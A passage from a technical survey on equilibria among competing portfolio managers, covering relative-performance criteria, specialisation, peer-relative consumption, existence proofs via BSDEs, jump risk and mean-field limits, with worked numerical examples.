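which equals the log investor's position divided by the average position in equilibrium. A manager's effective tolerance is then

(1 − θ/θ_crit)δ + θ/θ_crit.

The effective tolerance is a weighted average of δ and 1 as long as θ is below the critical weight θ_crit. Above it, the effective tolerance and δ are on opposite sides of 1, the value for log utility, so a bold manager invests like a cautious one and a cautious manager like a bold one. In the example, θ_crit is 1/3, so θ = 0.8 is far above it. The effective tolerance for δ = 2 is then −0.4, which can't describe a real attitude to risk. Lacker and Soret therefore warn against reading the number too literally.

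Equal weights do not always preserve the order either, if the average leaves the manager out. Give the three managers in the small market a weight of 0.5 each, and let manager 3's tolerance rise while the other two keep theirs:

| Tolerance of manager 3 | Manager 1 (δ = 1) | Manager 2 (δ = 2) | Manager 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 7.08 |

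In the last row, manager 2 is twice as risk tolerant as manager 1 but holds a third as much stock. The order changes exactly where manager 3's tolerance reaches 5, which is the limit 1 + (n − 1)/θ from before. When all managers trade the same stock, have the same weight θ, and have risk tolerances below that limit, the more tolerant manager always holds more. So a client who wants a cautious fund can't just pick the manager with the lowest risk tolerance, because a manager's holdings also depend on the rivals.

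### Two specialists

Financial economists found the same sign change in separate work. *Competition among Portfolio Managers and Asset Specialization* (Basak and Makarov, 2013) studies two managers who each trade one stock, where the two stocks have a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. Each manager starts with wealth 1 and has power utility under the multiplicative criterion. Because each has only one rival, the arithmetic and geometric means of rivals' wealth are equal.

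Money flows can produce this reward even if the manager feels no envy. Suppose a manager cares only about the size of the fund, and new money multiplies the fund by R^α at the end, where R is the ratio of the manager's wealth to the rival's. Basak and Makarov point out that such a manager behaves as if θ = α/(1 + α). If a lead of 1% brings in 1% more money, α is 1 and θ is 0.5.

The flows also change the manager's effective risk tolerance. The fund's final size is the ratio criterion raised to the power 1 + α, which makes a cautious manager more cautious and a bold one bolder. With α = 1, a tolerance of 0.5 becomes 0.33 and one of 1.5 becomes 3. A manager with a tolerance of 2 becomes risk neutral, and no finite position is best. The argument from money flows therefore supports the model better for cautious managers than for very bold ones.

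The best response is the formula given earlier for a rival who trades another stock, so a manager with a tolerance below 1 imitates the rival and one with a tolerance above 1 does the opposite. Basak and Makarov explain that when a rival takes risk, cautious managers buy stock to reduce the volatility of their relative return, which works because the two stocks tend to move together, while bold managers sell stock to reduce the volatility of their fund's own return.

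Write M₁ and M₂ for the Merton portfolios. If both stocks have the same volatility, the equilibrium is

π₁ = (M₁ + ρθ₁(1 − δ₁)M₂) / (1 − ρ²θ₁θ₂(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)),

and the same with the indices swapped for manager 2. Suppose both stocks have the small market's drift and volatility, with a correlation of 0.64 and weights of 0.5. A manager with δ = 0.5 then holds 0.98 instead of 0.63, while the rival with δ = 2 holds 2.19 instead of 2.5. One imitates and the other opposes, and their positions move closer together.

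A more risk-averse manager can also hold more of a poor stock. Suppose manager 1's stock has a drift of only 0.02 and everything else, including the rival, is unchanged. At δ = 1, manager 1 holds 0.5. At δ = 0.25, the Merton portfolio falls to 0.125, but the equilibrium position rises to 0.67. Most of that position is a hedge against the rival, who holds a lot of their own stock because it offers a much higher return for its risk.

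### When equilibria are missing or multiple

The model has no unique equilibrium when the denominator is zero, so Basak and Makarov's statement that one always exists is slightly too strong. For example, with a correlation of 0.5, weights of 1 and tolerances of 3, two managers with equally good stocks each want to hold the Merton amount minus the other's position. Infinitely many pairs of positions satisfy both conditions, but no pair does if one stock is better.

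They also want the equilibrium to be stable, meaning that repeated best responses return to it after a disturbance, and they require a positive denominator for this. In the most extreme case, with both weights and the correlation equal to 1, they report that the condition holds for 86% of pairs of managers whose risk aversions 1/δ lie between 0 and 5. The denominator is positive for 98% of those pairs. The 86% figure matches a stricter condition, which convergence requires, that the product of the two managers' response slopes lies between −1 and 1. The pairs that have a positive denominator but fail the stricter condition combine a very bold manager with a cautious one. The cautious manager follows the bold one, the bold one moves away, and their positions swing further apart with each round of responses.

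The problems with equilibrium are more serious in Basak and Makarov's other model, where a manager cares about relative performance only when it is above a threshold. Bhasin (2014), in *Strategic Asset Allocation in Money Management (Digest Summary)*, describes the setting as two managers who try to outperform each other to attract client money. The model may have several equilibria or none, which Basak and Makarov attribute to the asymmetry of the reward.

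The threshold creates a kink in the manager's payoff. Below it, an extra 1% of wealth is worth 1% to the manager, and above it the same 1% also brings in new clients. A manager close to the threshold may therefore prefer a gamble that ends either well ahead of the rival or well behind. This requires a portfolio that differs from the rival's, with either much more risk or much less. As the rival's position changes, the best response can jump from one to the other. Best-response functions with jumps may not intersect, in which case there is no equilibrium, or they may intersect more than once. If two identical managers have an equilibrium in which one is aggressive and the other timid, swapping their roles gives another, and the model does not determine which manager takes which role.

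### Managers may prefer to specialise

With smooth rewards, Basak and Makarov go on to ask whether managers would choose specialisation if they could trade both stocks. In their baseline each stock has an excess return of 20% and a volatility of 15%, the correlation is 0.5 and both weights are 0.9. Evaluating their formulas for two identical managers over one year gives opposite answers for bold and cautious pairs:

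- With a risk aversion of 0.8 (δ = 1.25), both managers gain from an agreement to keep to separate stocks. The gain is worth about 19% of starting wealth.
- With a risk aversion of 3 (δ = 0.33), both lose. Each would give up about 33% of starting wealth to be allowed to trade both stocks.

Bold managers give up diversification, but their funds drift apart, which they like because they welcome spread in relative wealth on a logarithmic scale. If both managers could trade both stocks, they would hold identical portfolios and their relative wealth would never change. The direction of these effects is more believable than the percentages, which depend heavily on a baseline in which the bold specialists hold about ten times their wealth in stock.

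### Consumption measured against peers

Managers can also compete in what they spend along the way. Lacker and Soret offer two readings of this. For a fund, consumption can stand for equipment, technology and staff benefits, which attract clients and employees. For a household, it is keeping up with the neighbours. Let cₜ be the rate of consumption as a fraction of wealth. The objective in Lacker and Soret's model is the expected value of

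∫ U(cₜXₜ/C̄ₜ^θ) dt + ε U(X_T/X̄_T^θ),

where C̄ and X̄ are the geometric means of everybody's consumption and wealth, and ε is the weight on final wealth.

The stock positions are the same as in the game without consumption, and ε does not affect them. Under power utility, a manager who consumes has less wealth but keeps the same fraction of it in stock. In the model of Du and colleagues, by contrast, consumption made stock positions shrink over time because managers had exponential utility.

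The consumption rate depends on time but not on wealth:

c(t) = 1 / (1/β + (1/c_T − 1/β) exp(−β(T − t))).

Here c_T is the rate at the final date, which depends on the weights ε and equals 1 if ε = 1 for everybody. The constant β collects the effects of the market and the rivals. With a single stock it is

β = (μ²/2σ²) × δ̃(1 − δ̃),

where δ̃ is the effective risk tolerance from before. The consumption rate rises over time if β is below c_T and falls if β is above it. A small ε means little interest in final wealth, so c_T is high and spending speeds up towards the end.

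In the small market, competition changes consumption only modestly. With ε = 1 and a horizon of one year, manager 3 initially consumes at a rate of 0.43 a year without rivals and 0.48 in equilibrium. Both rates rise to 1.

Lacker and Soret find more dramatic reversals, in which competition turns a rising consumption path into a falling one. In their illustration, a solo investor's consumption rate falls only if the risk tolerance is between about 0.09 and 0.91. A competitive investor's rate with θ = 0.8 falls for tolerances between 1.16 and 2.69, because θ is above the critical weight of 0.52 and the effective tolerance is then below 1. But the stock in this illustration has a drift of 500% a year and a volatility of 100%. With ε = 1, the rate can fall only if the drift is at least 2.8 times the volatility, and in the small market the drift is a quarter of the volatility. For ordinary stocks,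 a falling path requires a larger weight on final wealth.

### Separating risk from timing

Power utility uses a single parameter for both the willingness to accept risk and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is the willingness to move consumption from one date to another when the return on waiting changes. This forces the two to be equal, so an investor with a risk aversion of 2 must have an elasticity of 0.5. Dianetti, Riedel and Stanca (2024) point out in *Optimal Consumption and Investment under Relative Performance Criteria with Epstein-Zin Utility* that estimates of the elasticity are frequently above 1.

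Epstein-Zin preferences separate the two. Utility V at each date depends on current consumption and on V itself at later dates, so it has to be worked out backwards from the end with a BSDE. If C is consumption relative to the peers, e the elasticity and r the discount rate, current consumption contributes

r · (1 − 1/δ)/(1 − 1/e) · V · ((C/m)^(1−1/e) − 1)

per unit of time. The number m is the sure level of relative consumption with U(m) = V. Risk tolerance enters through m, and the elasticity governs how the manager weighs consumption now against m. If e = δ, the preferences are those of ordinary power utility.

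Dianetti and colleagues found exactly one equilibrium in which stock fractions are constant and consumption rates depend only on time. The stock positions do not depend on the elasticity. They are the same as in Theorem 14, so the sign change at δ = 1 depends only on risk tolerance. In a finite group, their formula differs from the Merton portfolio even when the stocks share no common noise. As with exponential utility, this difference arises only because the manager is counted in the average, though Dianetti and colleagues interpret it as an effect of competition.

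Consumption follows the same formula as before, but β now depends on both parameters and c_T on the elasticity. In the illustration of Dianetti and colleagues, risk aversion is 2 and both the discount rate and ε are 1. With the population values they chose, β works out as

1 + (e − 1)(0.8 − 0.4θ).

For θ = 0.5, an investor with an elasticity of 0.5 raises their consumption rate from 0.82 to 1 over one year, while an investor with an elasticity of 1.5 lowers it from 1.20 to 1. Both hold the same stock portfolio and face the same rivals. A model with power utility would allow only the rising path.

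The illustration uses an extreme discount rate of 100% a year. The effect can also run the other way, and Dianetti and colleagues describe a case in which the more elastic investor postpones consumption because the return on waiting is high enough. With the same risk aversion and discount rate but no rivals, that would require a drift of more than twice the volatility. For a risk aversion of 2, their theorem covers elasticities up to 0.5 and above 1, but none in between.

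## Checking that an equilibrium exists in more general markets

In the markets so far, drifts and volatilities are constant, and a reader can confirm an equilibrium by substituting numbers into the best-response formulas. With random volatility, crashes or trading limits, there may be no such formulas, so we have to prove that an equilibrium exists. The proof is easy if all managers can make the same investments, but if they can't, some markets that look well behaved have no equilibrium.

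### One market for everybody

A manager who can trade everything the rivals trade can match their average wealth by holding their average portfolio. Bäuerle and Göll base the three-step method in *Nash equilibria for relative investors via no-arbitrage arguments* on this fact.

1. Price the debt to the rivals, which is θ times their average final wealth. If the market offers no riskless profits, producing that sum costs exactly θ times their average starting wealth, whatever portfolios they choose.
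2. Solve the manager's ordinary problem. Subtract the price of the debt from the manager's starting wealth, and find the portfolio uᵢ that maximises the expected utility of the rest, as if there were no rivals.
3. Recover the actual portfolios from πᵢ = uᵢ + θᵢ × (average position of the others).

The third step gives n linear equations for each stock, on each date and in each scenario. The averaging step from the exponential case solves them, and the solution is unique if

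Σ θᵢ/(n − 1 + θᵢ) < 1.

In the small market the sum is 0.6. Each term is at most 1/n and equals 1/n only when θᵢ = 1, so the condition fails only if every manager cares about nothing but the gap. In Bäuerle and Göll's own version, the condition always holds because dividing the rivals' total by n instead of n − 1 rules out that case.

None of the steps depends on how prices move or on the exact form of the utility function. The game has exactly one equilibrium if each manager's problem without rivals has exactly one solution. If a manager has no best portfolio even without rivals, like a risk-neutral investor facing a stock with positive drift, the game has no equilibrium. The method also works in incomplete markets, where trading cannot produce every payoff. Bäuerle and Göll apply it to stocks that jump, to a model with random volatility and to a discrete-time market in which the price moves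 up or down at each step.

Jumps are a good test, because they ruin many other methods. Suppose the stock in the small market also loses half its value about once every 20 years, and that its drift between crashes rises enough to keep the expected return at 5%. With exponential utility, a manager without rivals then holds δm in stock, where m solves

0.05 − 0.04m − 0.025(exp(0.5m) − 1) = 0.

The solution is about 0.90, compared with 1.25 without crashes. The equilibrium is linear in the solo portfolios, so all three positions fall by the same 28%: from 4 to 2.87, from 5 to 3.59, and from 6 to 4.30.

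Two earlier conclusions about exponential utility and a common stock extend to other utilities. There are no other equilibria, even among policies that depend on wealth. Managers also gain nothing by cooperating, because the equilibrium policies maximise any weighted sum of their expected utilities. For specialists with exponential utility, Lacker and Zariphopoulou remark only that their argument in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria* could be adapted to exclude other equilibria whose positions vary with time but not with wealth.

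The argument requires that a manager can add any multiple of the rivals' portfolio to his or her own, so it fails under a ban on short selling, a cap on holdings, or asset specialisation.

### Ratios in a complete market

The ratio criterion needs a different argument because the geometric mean G of the rivals' wealth, unlike the average, is not itself the wealth of a portfolio. A manager cannot match G just by copying the rivals, so Tanana assumes a complete market, in which trading can produce any final payoff at a known price.

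Let q be the price today of one unit of money paid in a given scenario, divided by the probability of that scenario. At a best response, an extra unit of money must add utility in proportion to its price:

U′(X/G^θ) / G^θ = C q.

The constant C is the same in every scenario, and the manager's starting wealth determines it. Tanana proves that, provided expected utilities are finite, wealths form an equilibrium if they satisfy this equation for every manager and each manager's wealth costs exactly that manager's starting wealth. Every equilibrium has this form.

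Finding an equilibrium now takes two inversions. The first goes from the prices q and the constants C to everybody's wealth in each scenario. It is easiest to follow for power utility, where taking logarithms turns the equation into

log Xᵢ = −δᵢ log(Cᵢq) + θᵢ(1 − δᵢ) × (average log wealth of the others).

This is again a linear system, with the same factor 1 − δ as in the best response for power utility. It can fail in the same way. For the earlier pair of managers with θ = 0.5 and tolerances of 2 and 5, the equations are

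2 log X₁ + log X₂ = −4 log(C₁q),

2 log X₁ + log X₂ = −5 log(C₂q).

The left-hand sides are equal, but the right-hand sides differ unless q is the same in every scenario, which would mean the stock has no drift. Tanana rules this out by requiring each manager's relative risk aversion to stay above a level that depends only on the manager's weight and the number of managers.

The second inversion recovers the constants C from the starting wealths. With power utility this causes no difficulty, because changing a fund's starting wealth only rescales the problem. With other utilities, richer managers may take proportionally more or less risk, so each starting wealth affects all the managers' constants. For N managers, the question is then whether the map from the logarithms of the constants to the logarithms of the starting wealths, which takes Rᴺ to Rᴺ, has an inverse.

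To answer it, Tanana uses a theorem that goes back at least to Hadamard. A smooth map from Rᴺ to itself has a smooth inverse if and only if its matrix of derivatives is invertible everywhere and it sends points far from the origin to points far from the origin. Both conditions hold in her two special cases, utilities close to power utility and small competition weights. As the utilities approach power utility, the equilibria approach those of power utility. As the competition weights shrink to zero, the equilibria approach the portfolios of managers without rivals. Outside these cases, a modeller can use her own theorem to identify which map to examine, but that map may have no inverse.

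### From a constrained manager to a quadratic equation

If managers face different trading limits, no change of variables removes the rivals from each manager's problem. The usual tool is then a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE), which has a fairly concrete meaning for exponential utility.

Suppose a manager has wealth X before the final date. Let Y be the amount that makes a guaranteed final score of X − Y exactly as good as continuing to trade. Y is the cash value of what will be subtracted from the score for the rivals' performance, minus the value of the manager's own remaining trading opportunities. On the final date there is no trading left, so Y equals θ times the rivals' average wealth, or their average gain if everybody starts from zero. Before then, Z measures how strongly Y reacts to market shocks.

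With one stock, the dynamic-programming condition from the best-response problem determines how Y must change:

dY = (δμ²/(2σ²) − D²/(2δ)) dt + Z dŴ.

Here σ dŴ is the stock's return, including its drift. D is the distance from the manager's preferred exposure, Z + δμ/σ, to the nearest exposure the trading limits permit. D is squared because exponential utility values a small risk by its variance, so the equation is a quadratic BSDE.

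Manager 2 in the small market provides a check. If the rivals hold 4 and there are no limits, D is zero and Y starts at −0.0625 for a one-year horizon, so the manager's equivalent sure gain is 0.0625, as before. If manager 2 cannot hold any stock, Y starts at 0.14, which is the sum manager 2 would need at the start to be as well off as with no debt and no trading.

With the rivals' policies fixed, this is a single equation. In an equilibrium, manager i's final value contains the rivals' gains, which depend on their positions and therefore on their own Z. The rivals' final values also contain manager i's gains, so the N managers' equations have to be solved together. Espinosa and Touzi rearrange the system so that the final values no longer contain the rivals' gains. The equations are still linked, because the drift of each one now contains squares of terms that involve every manager's shocks.

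The system becomes simple again if drifts and volatilities are deterministic, meaning that any changes over time are known in advance. Z can then be deterministic too, which leaves a set of ordinary equations for each date. Espinosa and Touzi use this to prove that an equilibrium exists when managers have exponential utility and each may trade only certain combinations of stocks, provided their common weight meets the condition given earlier.

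Frei and dos Reis prove the same result for any closed convex set of permitted portfolios, which covers position caps and bans on short selling, as long as the product of the weights is below 1. They also give a proof without BSDEs. If the rivals' positions are known in advance, the manager's best response is also known in advance, so it is enough to look for an equilibrium among such positions.

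For example, suppose a regulator allows manager 3 in the small market to hold at most 4. The positions change from 4, 5 and 6 to 3.33, 4.33 and 4, so capping one fund also lowers both rivals' holdings. Manager 3 would prefer to hold 5.67. A cap never makes a manager react more strongly to rivals, so repeated best responses still converge when every weight is below 1.

### How one manager can ruin another

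Frei and dos Reis allow random drifts and volatilities, and managers in their model may also have a bounded payment to make or receive on the final date. There is still exactly one equilibrium if all managers face the same restrictions, but there may be none if the restrictions differ. A manager with more investment options can choose a risky but worthwhile strategy that harms a more restricted manager who is judged against it.

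Frei and dos Reis first show the difficulty in two equations:

dY₁ = Z₁ dW, with Y₁ = ξ on the final date T,

dY₂ = −(Z₁² + ½Z₂²) dt + Z₂ dW, with Y₂ = 0 on the final date.

The random final value ξ is bounded, say between −1.11 and 1.11. The first equation is harmless, since Y₁ is always the expected value of ξ given what is known so far, and so has the same bounds. The second has no solution unless

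E[exp(∫ Z₁² dt)]

is finite, in which case Y₂ can start at the logarithm of this number. The total of the squared fluctuations in Y₁ matters here, and a bounded process can fluctuate a great deal.

Frei (2014), in *Splitting multidimensional BSDEs and finding local equilibria*, gives a process for which the expectation is infinite. Let Z₁ equal c/√(T − t), where c = π/√8 ≈ 1.11, and stop as soon as Y₁ reaches c or −c. This resembles a gambler who raises the stakes as closing time approaches but leaves after winning or losing a fixed sum. Each time the remaining period shrinks by a factor of e, the exponential in the expectation grows by a factor of about 3.43 for those still playing, and the probability of still playing eventually falls by the same factor. Each stage therefore adds about the same amount to the expectation, and there are infinitely many stages before closing time.

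Scaling all the bets down by a common factor makes the expectation finite:

| Size of the bets | Largest possible ξ | E[exp(∫ Z₁² dt)] | Y₂ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 6.39 | 1.86 |
| 99% | 1.10 | 63.7 | 4.15 |
| 100% | 1.11 | infinite | no solution |

Kobylanski proved in 2000 that a single quadratic equation has a solution whenever its final value is bounded, however large the bound. With two equations, a bound on the final value ξ is not enough. The bound limits the values Y₁ can take but not how much Y₁ fluctuates, and the drift of Y₂ depends on those fluctuations.

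The same mechanism can operate between two managers. Suppose manager 1 must make a bounded payment that depends on a shock W, and can trade only a stock that reacts equally to W and to an independent shock W′. Hedging the payment with this stock also exposes manager 1 to W′. Manager 2 is compared with manager 1 but cannot trade the stock. Given the history of W, the part of manager 1's gain that comes from W′ is normal with some variance V, and it multiplies manager 2's expected loss of utility by

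exp(θ²V/(2δ²)),

with manager 2's θ and δ. For some bounded payments, the hedge grows so fast near the end that the average of this factor is infinite if manager 2 is cautious enough. Manager 2's expected utility is then minus infinity. Manager 1 meanwhile has an ordinary hedging problem with a finite value, and need not even know that manager 2 exists.

Limiting the total fluctuation instead of the final value does not guarantee an equilibrium either. Frei constructs a system of three equations in which the total of the first process's squared fluctuations is bounded. The drift of the second equation contains these squares, so the second process has to fluctuate as they turn out larger or smaller than expected. The second process's squared fluctuations can then make the third equation unsolvable.

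### Giving up a little utility

Frei and dos Reis's remedy is an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, in which no manager could gain more than ε in expected utility by switching policies. One exists for every ε > 0, however small. It requires managers with more investment possibilities to accept slightly less than their best result, which Frei and dos Reis call solidarity.

The two equations suggest how small the loss can be. Suppose Y₁ is the wealth of a manager with δ = 1 who is hedging ξ. If the manager cuts every position by 1%, then 1% of ξ is left unhedged, and the manager loses only about 0.00006. The equation for Y₂, which had no solution before, now has one that starts at 4.15. Many managers would ignore such a small loss, and trading costs could easily exceed it.

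But the manager who makes the sacrifice gets nothing for it. A smaller ε also doesn't bring the managers closer to a satisfactory exact equilibrium. With a cut of 0.1%, Y₂ starts at 6.46, and it grows without bound as the cut shrinks. The restricted manager depends on the other's restraint, so a rule that limits positions near the end of the period seems safer than relying on goodwill.

Another approach, proposed in Frei's later paper, is to divide the period into finitely many shorter ones and look for an equilibrium in each. Such local equilibria exist in general in his model of relative performance, even where there is none for the whole period. The dates that separate the shorter periods may depend on how the market develops. In each period, the equations leave out the extra cost of risk in later periods, which can make the full system unsolvable. This approach might suit managers whose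 pay depends on separate quarterly reviews, but it leaves out part of the problem for a manager with one bonus at the end of the year.

### Conditions that rule out the explosion

Equilibria can still exist when the market has random coefficients. *Competitive optimal portfolio selection in a non-Markovian financial market* obtains them for both exponential and power utility. For exponential utility, the result has three cases, depending on the market and the competition weights. For power utility, the paper admits the largest class of policies for which the game makes sense, and the proof no longer shows that the equilibrium is unique in this class. The missing step is to prove that a quadratic BSDE with unbounded coefficients has a unique solution, which the paper describes as "beyond our ability".

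Mathematicians have also looked for conditions on the equations themselves. Some theorems cover systems in which each drift contains the square of only its own Z. Others cover triangular systems, in which each drift may also contain the squares of the Zs from earlier equations. The triangular form is not sufficient by itself, since the two equations in Frei and dos Reis's counterexample have it. A third group of theorems covers Markovian systems, where everything depends on the current values of a few state variables. The counterexample falls outside this group because its final value depends on the path of the shocks and not only on where they end.

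If a system has none of these forms, its solution may still exist if the final values are small enough. The difficulty with an older condition of this kind is that it becomes stricter with each additional manager. Horst, Schmidek and Zhang (2026), in *Multidimensional quadratic BSDEs with weak interactions and their applications in mean-field games*, found one that does not. They call the interaction weak if the following number is below 1:

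256C²(1 + 2C² + 2C²/T²) exp(βT) R².

C measures the total strength of the quadratic terms in one manager's equation, and β that of the linear terms. R measures the combined size of a single manager's final value and the part of the drift that does not depend on Y or Z. The sum of the coefficients on products of different shocks must stay bounded, however many managers there are. This is natural when a manager reacts to an average, because each rival's share of the average shrinks as the group grows.

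Solutions can exist even when the condition fails by a wide margin. In Frei and dos Reis's two equations C is 1.5, so with T = 1 the condition guarantees a solution only if ξ stays below about 0.0066 in absolute value. For the scaled bets in the table, solutions exist for any bound below 1.11, almost 170 times as large. The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only among small solutions. Horst and colleagues point to a system of two equations with final values of zero that has a non-zero solution as well as the zero one.

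Their theorem does not establish whether an equilibrium exists in the relative performance game, either. They apply it to managers whose average position affects stock returns. It also requires bounded final values, but the rivals' trading gains are usually unbounded.

*Mean-field quadratic BSDEs and related mean-field portfolio games of controls* (Zhang, 2026) allows unbounded final values and does not need weak interaction, but it covers only the limit of infinitely many managers without common noise. Instead of bounding the final value, it requires the final value's sensitivity to earlier shocks to have a distribution with sufficiently thin tails. Without common noise, the population average is not random, so one manager's wild fluctuations cannot enter another's equation as they do in the counterexample. The applications are again a game in which trades affect returns and a model of contract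 prices, and neither involves relative wealth.

### Jump risk for specialists

Jumps caused no difficulty in a common market, where a manager can match the rivals' jumps by holding their stocks, but specialists cannot do this. *Mean field and N-agent games for optimal relative consumption-investment with jump risk* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each manager a separate stock with its own noise, common noise and independent jumps. Managers have power utility and compare both their consumption and their final wealth with their rivals' by ratios. A jump destroys everything the manager has in the stock, so wealth falls from X to (1 − π)X, where π is the fraction of wealth in the stock and must stay below 1. Taken literally, this means the stock price falls to zero, which is closer to a bankruptcy than to a market crash.

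Jiang and colleagues say that explicit equilibria for N managers are generally intractable. They instead solve the limit of infinitely many managers and prove that the resulting policies form an approximate equilibrium for N managers, with an error that tends to zero as N grows. Their theorem covers only risk tolerances above 1, and all managers become identical in the limit.

For stock positions, the finite game is easier to handle numerically than this suggests. If each rival keeps a constant fraction of wealth in stock, the rivals' jumps affect manager i's score but not the manager's choice. The best response then solves

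μ − π(ν² + σ²)/δ − θ(1 − 1/δ)σs − λ((1 − π)^(−1/δ) − 1) = 0,

where λ is the expected number of jumps per year and s is the rivals' average exposure to common noise. This is one equation in one unknown for each manager, and the managers are linked only through s. If all managers are identical, it reduces to Jiang and colleagues' equation for the limit.

Take the three managers with separate stocks, own noise of 0.12, common noise of 0.16 and a weight of 0.5. Let each stock be wiped out on average once in 50 years, with its expected return still at 5%. The fractions of wealth in stock are:

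| Manager | No jumps, no rivals | No jumps, equilibrium | Jumps, no rivals | Jumps, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (δ = 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 (δ = 2) | 2.5 | 1.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 3 (δ = 3) | 3.75 | 2.76 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Competition lowers manager 3's position by more than a quarter without jumps but by about 2% with them, because the risk of losing everything already keeps all three positions below 1. In a market with serious jump risk, an error in the competition weight would therefore matter much less than an error in λ.

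### Computing an equilibrium, and when not to trust it

A computer can often find an equilibrium by starting from a guess, solving each manager's problem in turn with the rivals' policies held fixed, and repeating this until the policies stop changing. For the jump example this takes only a few rounds. For BSDE systems the corresponding method is Picard iteration, which inserts the last round's Y and Z into the drift and solves the simpler equations that result. Horst and colleagues prove their existence theorem this way. Under the weak-interaction condition, each round brings the iterates from any two starting guesses closer together, so the iteration converges.

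Convergence on a computer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a computer works with finitely many dates, and explosions like the one in the counterexample occur in the last instant. Suppose the first process in the counterexample stops fluctuating shortly before the end of a year of 250 trading days, each six and a half hours long:

| Time left when the fluctuations stop | Y₂ at the start |
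|---|---|
| One day | 2.26 |
| One minute | 2.94 |
| One second | 3.24 |
| None | no solution |

Shortening the time step from a day to a second makes the calculation more than 20,000 times as long but raises the answer by less than half. Somebody comparing two fairly fine grids could easily mistake this slow growth for convergence. Random simulation makes the problem worse, because the expectation depends on rare scenarios that a sample will probably miss. Numerical work can locate an equilibrium once a theorem guarantees one, but it cannot replace the theorem when managers have different trading limits and the coefficients are random.

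### A checklist

The following checks are in the order in which they are easiest to carry out.

1. **Each manager alone.** Remove the rivals and see whether every manager has a best portfolio with finite expected utility. In a common market with the additive criterion, a failure here already rules out an equilibrium.
2. **Enough starting wealth.** If utility is undefined for negative numbers and the criterion is additive, each manager must start with more than θ times the rivals' average wealth.
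3. **The weights.** Under the additive criterion, look for a manager with a weight below 1. If there is none and everybody can trade the same stock with positive drift, there is no equilibrium. Very strong concern is also dangerous in other models. In *Equilibrium pricing under relative performance concerns* (2015), where prices adjust to the managers' demand, it can destroy the equilibrium too.
4. **The same investments.** If all managers can buy and sell the same assets freely and use the additive criterion, the first three checks are sufficient, even with jumps and random volatility.
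5. **Risk tolerance under the ratio criterion.** With power utility and a common market, an equilibrium exists if every tolerance is below 1 + (n − 1)/θ. With other utilities, use Tanana's two special cases or examine her map directly.
6. **Known coefficients.** With exponential utility, different trading limits are harmless if drifts and volatilities are known in advance, there are no extra payments and the product of the weights is below 1.
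7. **Random coefficients with different limits.** Here an equilibrium needs its own proof. Look for a special form of the equations or a weak-interaction condition, and check that the theorem allows unbounded final values.
8. **An acceptable substitute.** If no proof is available, decide whether an approximate equilibrium or a series of shorter ones would answer the question, and find out which manager has to give something up.

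## Replacing many rivals by a population average

In a group of 500 managers, each one makes up 0.2% of the average, so a change in one manager's policy barely moves it. A mean-field game is the limiting case with infinitely many managers, where no single manager can move the average and each can treat it as given. The rivals' own noise also drops out, because independent gains and losses cancel in a large enough group, so only the common noise still makes the average uncertain.

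The finite games with constant positions already have explicit solutions, so they hardly need this simplification, but harder models do. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou write down the equations for N managers with a general utility function and find that every manager's position depends on the derivatives of all the value functions, which may not be smooth. They call the system intractable and study the limit instead.

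### Guess the average, then make it consistent

In *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, one representative manager stands for the whole population. The procedure for exponential utility has four steps.

1. Draw the manager's type at random: starting wealth, risk tolerance δ, competition weight θ, and the drift μ, own noise ν and common noise σ of the manager's stock. If a third of the population has a tolerance of 1, the draw gives 1 with probability 1/3. The manager knows the result before trading starts.
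2. Guess the population's average final wealth A. It may depend on the common noise B but on nothing else that happens during the period.
3. Find the policy that maximises the expected value of −exp(−(X − θA)/δ) for each type, with A held fixed.
4. Compute the average final wealth that these policies produce for each path of the common noise, and check that it equals the guess.

Written as an equation, the last step is the consistency condition

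A = E[X* | B],

where X* is final wealth under the best policy. Once the path of B is known, all managers face independent draws of type and own noise, so the law of large numbers turns the average over managers into an expected value. If there is no common noise, A is an ordinary number.

With constant positions, the guess comes down to one number s, the population's average exposure to common noise. Step 3 then gives the best response already found for specialists, and step 4 requires that the average of σπ over all types equals s. Lacker and Zariphopoulou solve this in Theorem 10. Let

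φ = E[δμσ/(σ² + ν²)],  ψ = E[θσ²/(σ² + ν²)],

where the expected values run over types and must be finite. If ψ < 1, there is exactly one constant equilibrium, and in it a manager holds

π* = δμ/(σ² + ν²) + (θσ/(σ² + ν²)) · φ/(1 − ψ).

If ψ = 1, there is none. The formula is the finite one without the terms in 1/n.

Suppose the specialists' stocks all have μ = 0.05, ν = 0.12 and σ = 0.16, θ = 0.5 and the average tolerance is 2. Then φ = 0.4, ψ = 0.32 and s = 0.588, so each manager holds 1.18 more than the Merton portfolio. Managers with tolerances of 1, 2 and 3 hold 2.43, 3.68 and 4.93.

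If every manager trades the small market's single stock and each tolerance is equally common, the positions are 3.75, 5 and 6.25. These are the same figures we mistakenly got for three managers by forgetting to convert δ and θ. They are correct for an infinite group because counting the manager in the average makes no difference there.

For power utility the procedure is the same, with the geometric mean exp(E[log X* | B]) in place of A.

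### How good is the limit for 3, 10 or 100 managers?

To compare like with like, give the n specialists tolerances spaced evenly from 1 to 3, so that their mean is always 2, and judge each one against the average of the others. The stocks and the weight are those of the last example. Each manager's distance from the limit is then

0.32 × (average Merton portfolio − own Merton portfolio) / (n − 0.68),

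where 0.32 is θ times the correlation between two stocks.

| Managers | Position, δ = 1 | Position, δ = 3 | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.599 | 4.754 | 0.172 |
| 10 | 2.469 | 4.884 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 2.430 | 4.922 | 0.004 |
| Infinitely many | 2.426 | 4.926 | 0 |

The limit is off by 7% for the most cautious of three managers and by less than 2% for the most cautious of ten. The remaining error arises because each manager is compared with an average that excludes them, and a cautious manager's rivals are on average a little bolder than the whole population.

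Not knowing who is in the group can cause a larger error. If the tolerances are random draws between 1 and 3, the average tolerance of 100 managers differs from 2 by chance, which typically shifts a position by about 0.034. This shift is more than eight times the 0.004 in the table, and it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

Identical managers have no bolder or more cautious rivals, so their positions match the limit in a group of any size. Their welfare does not. All managers in the next table have a tolerance of 2:

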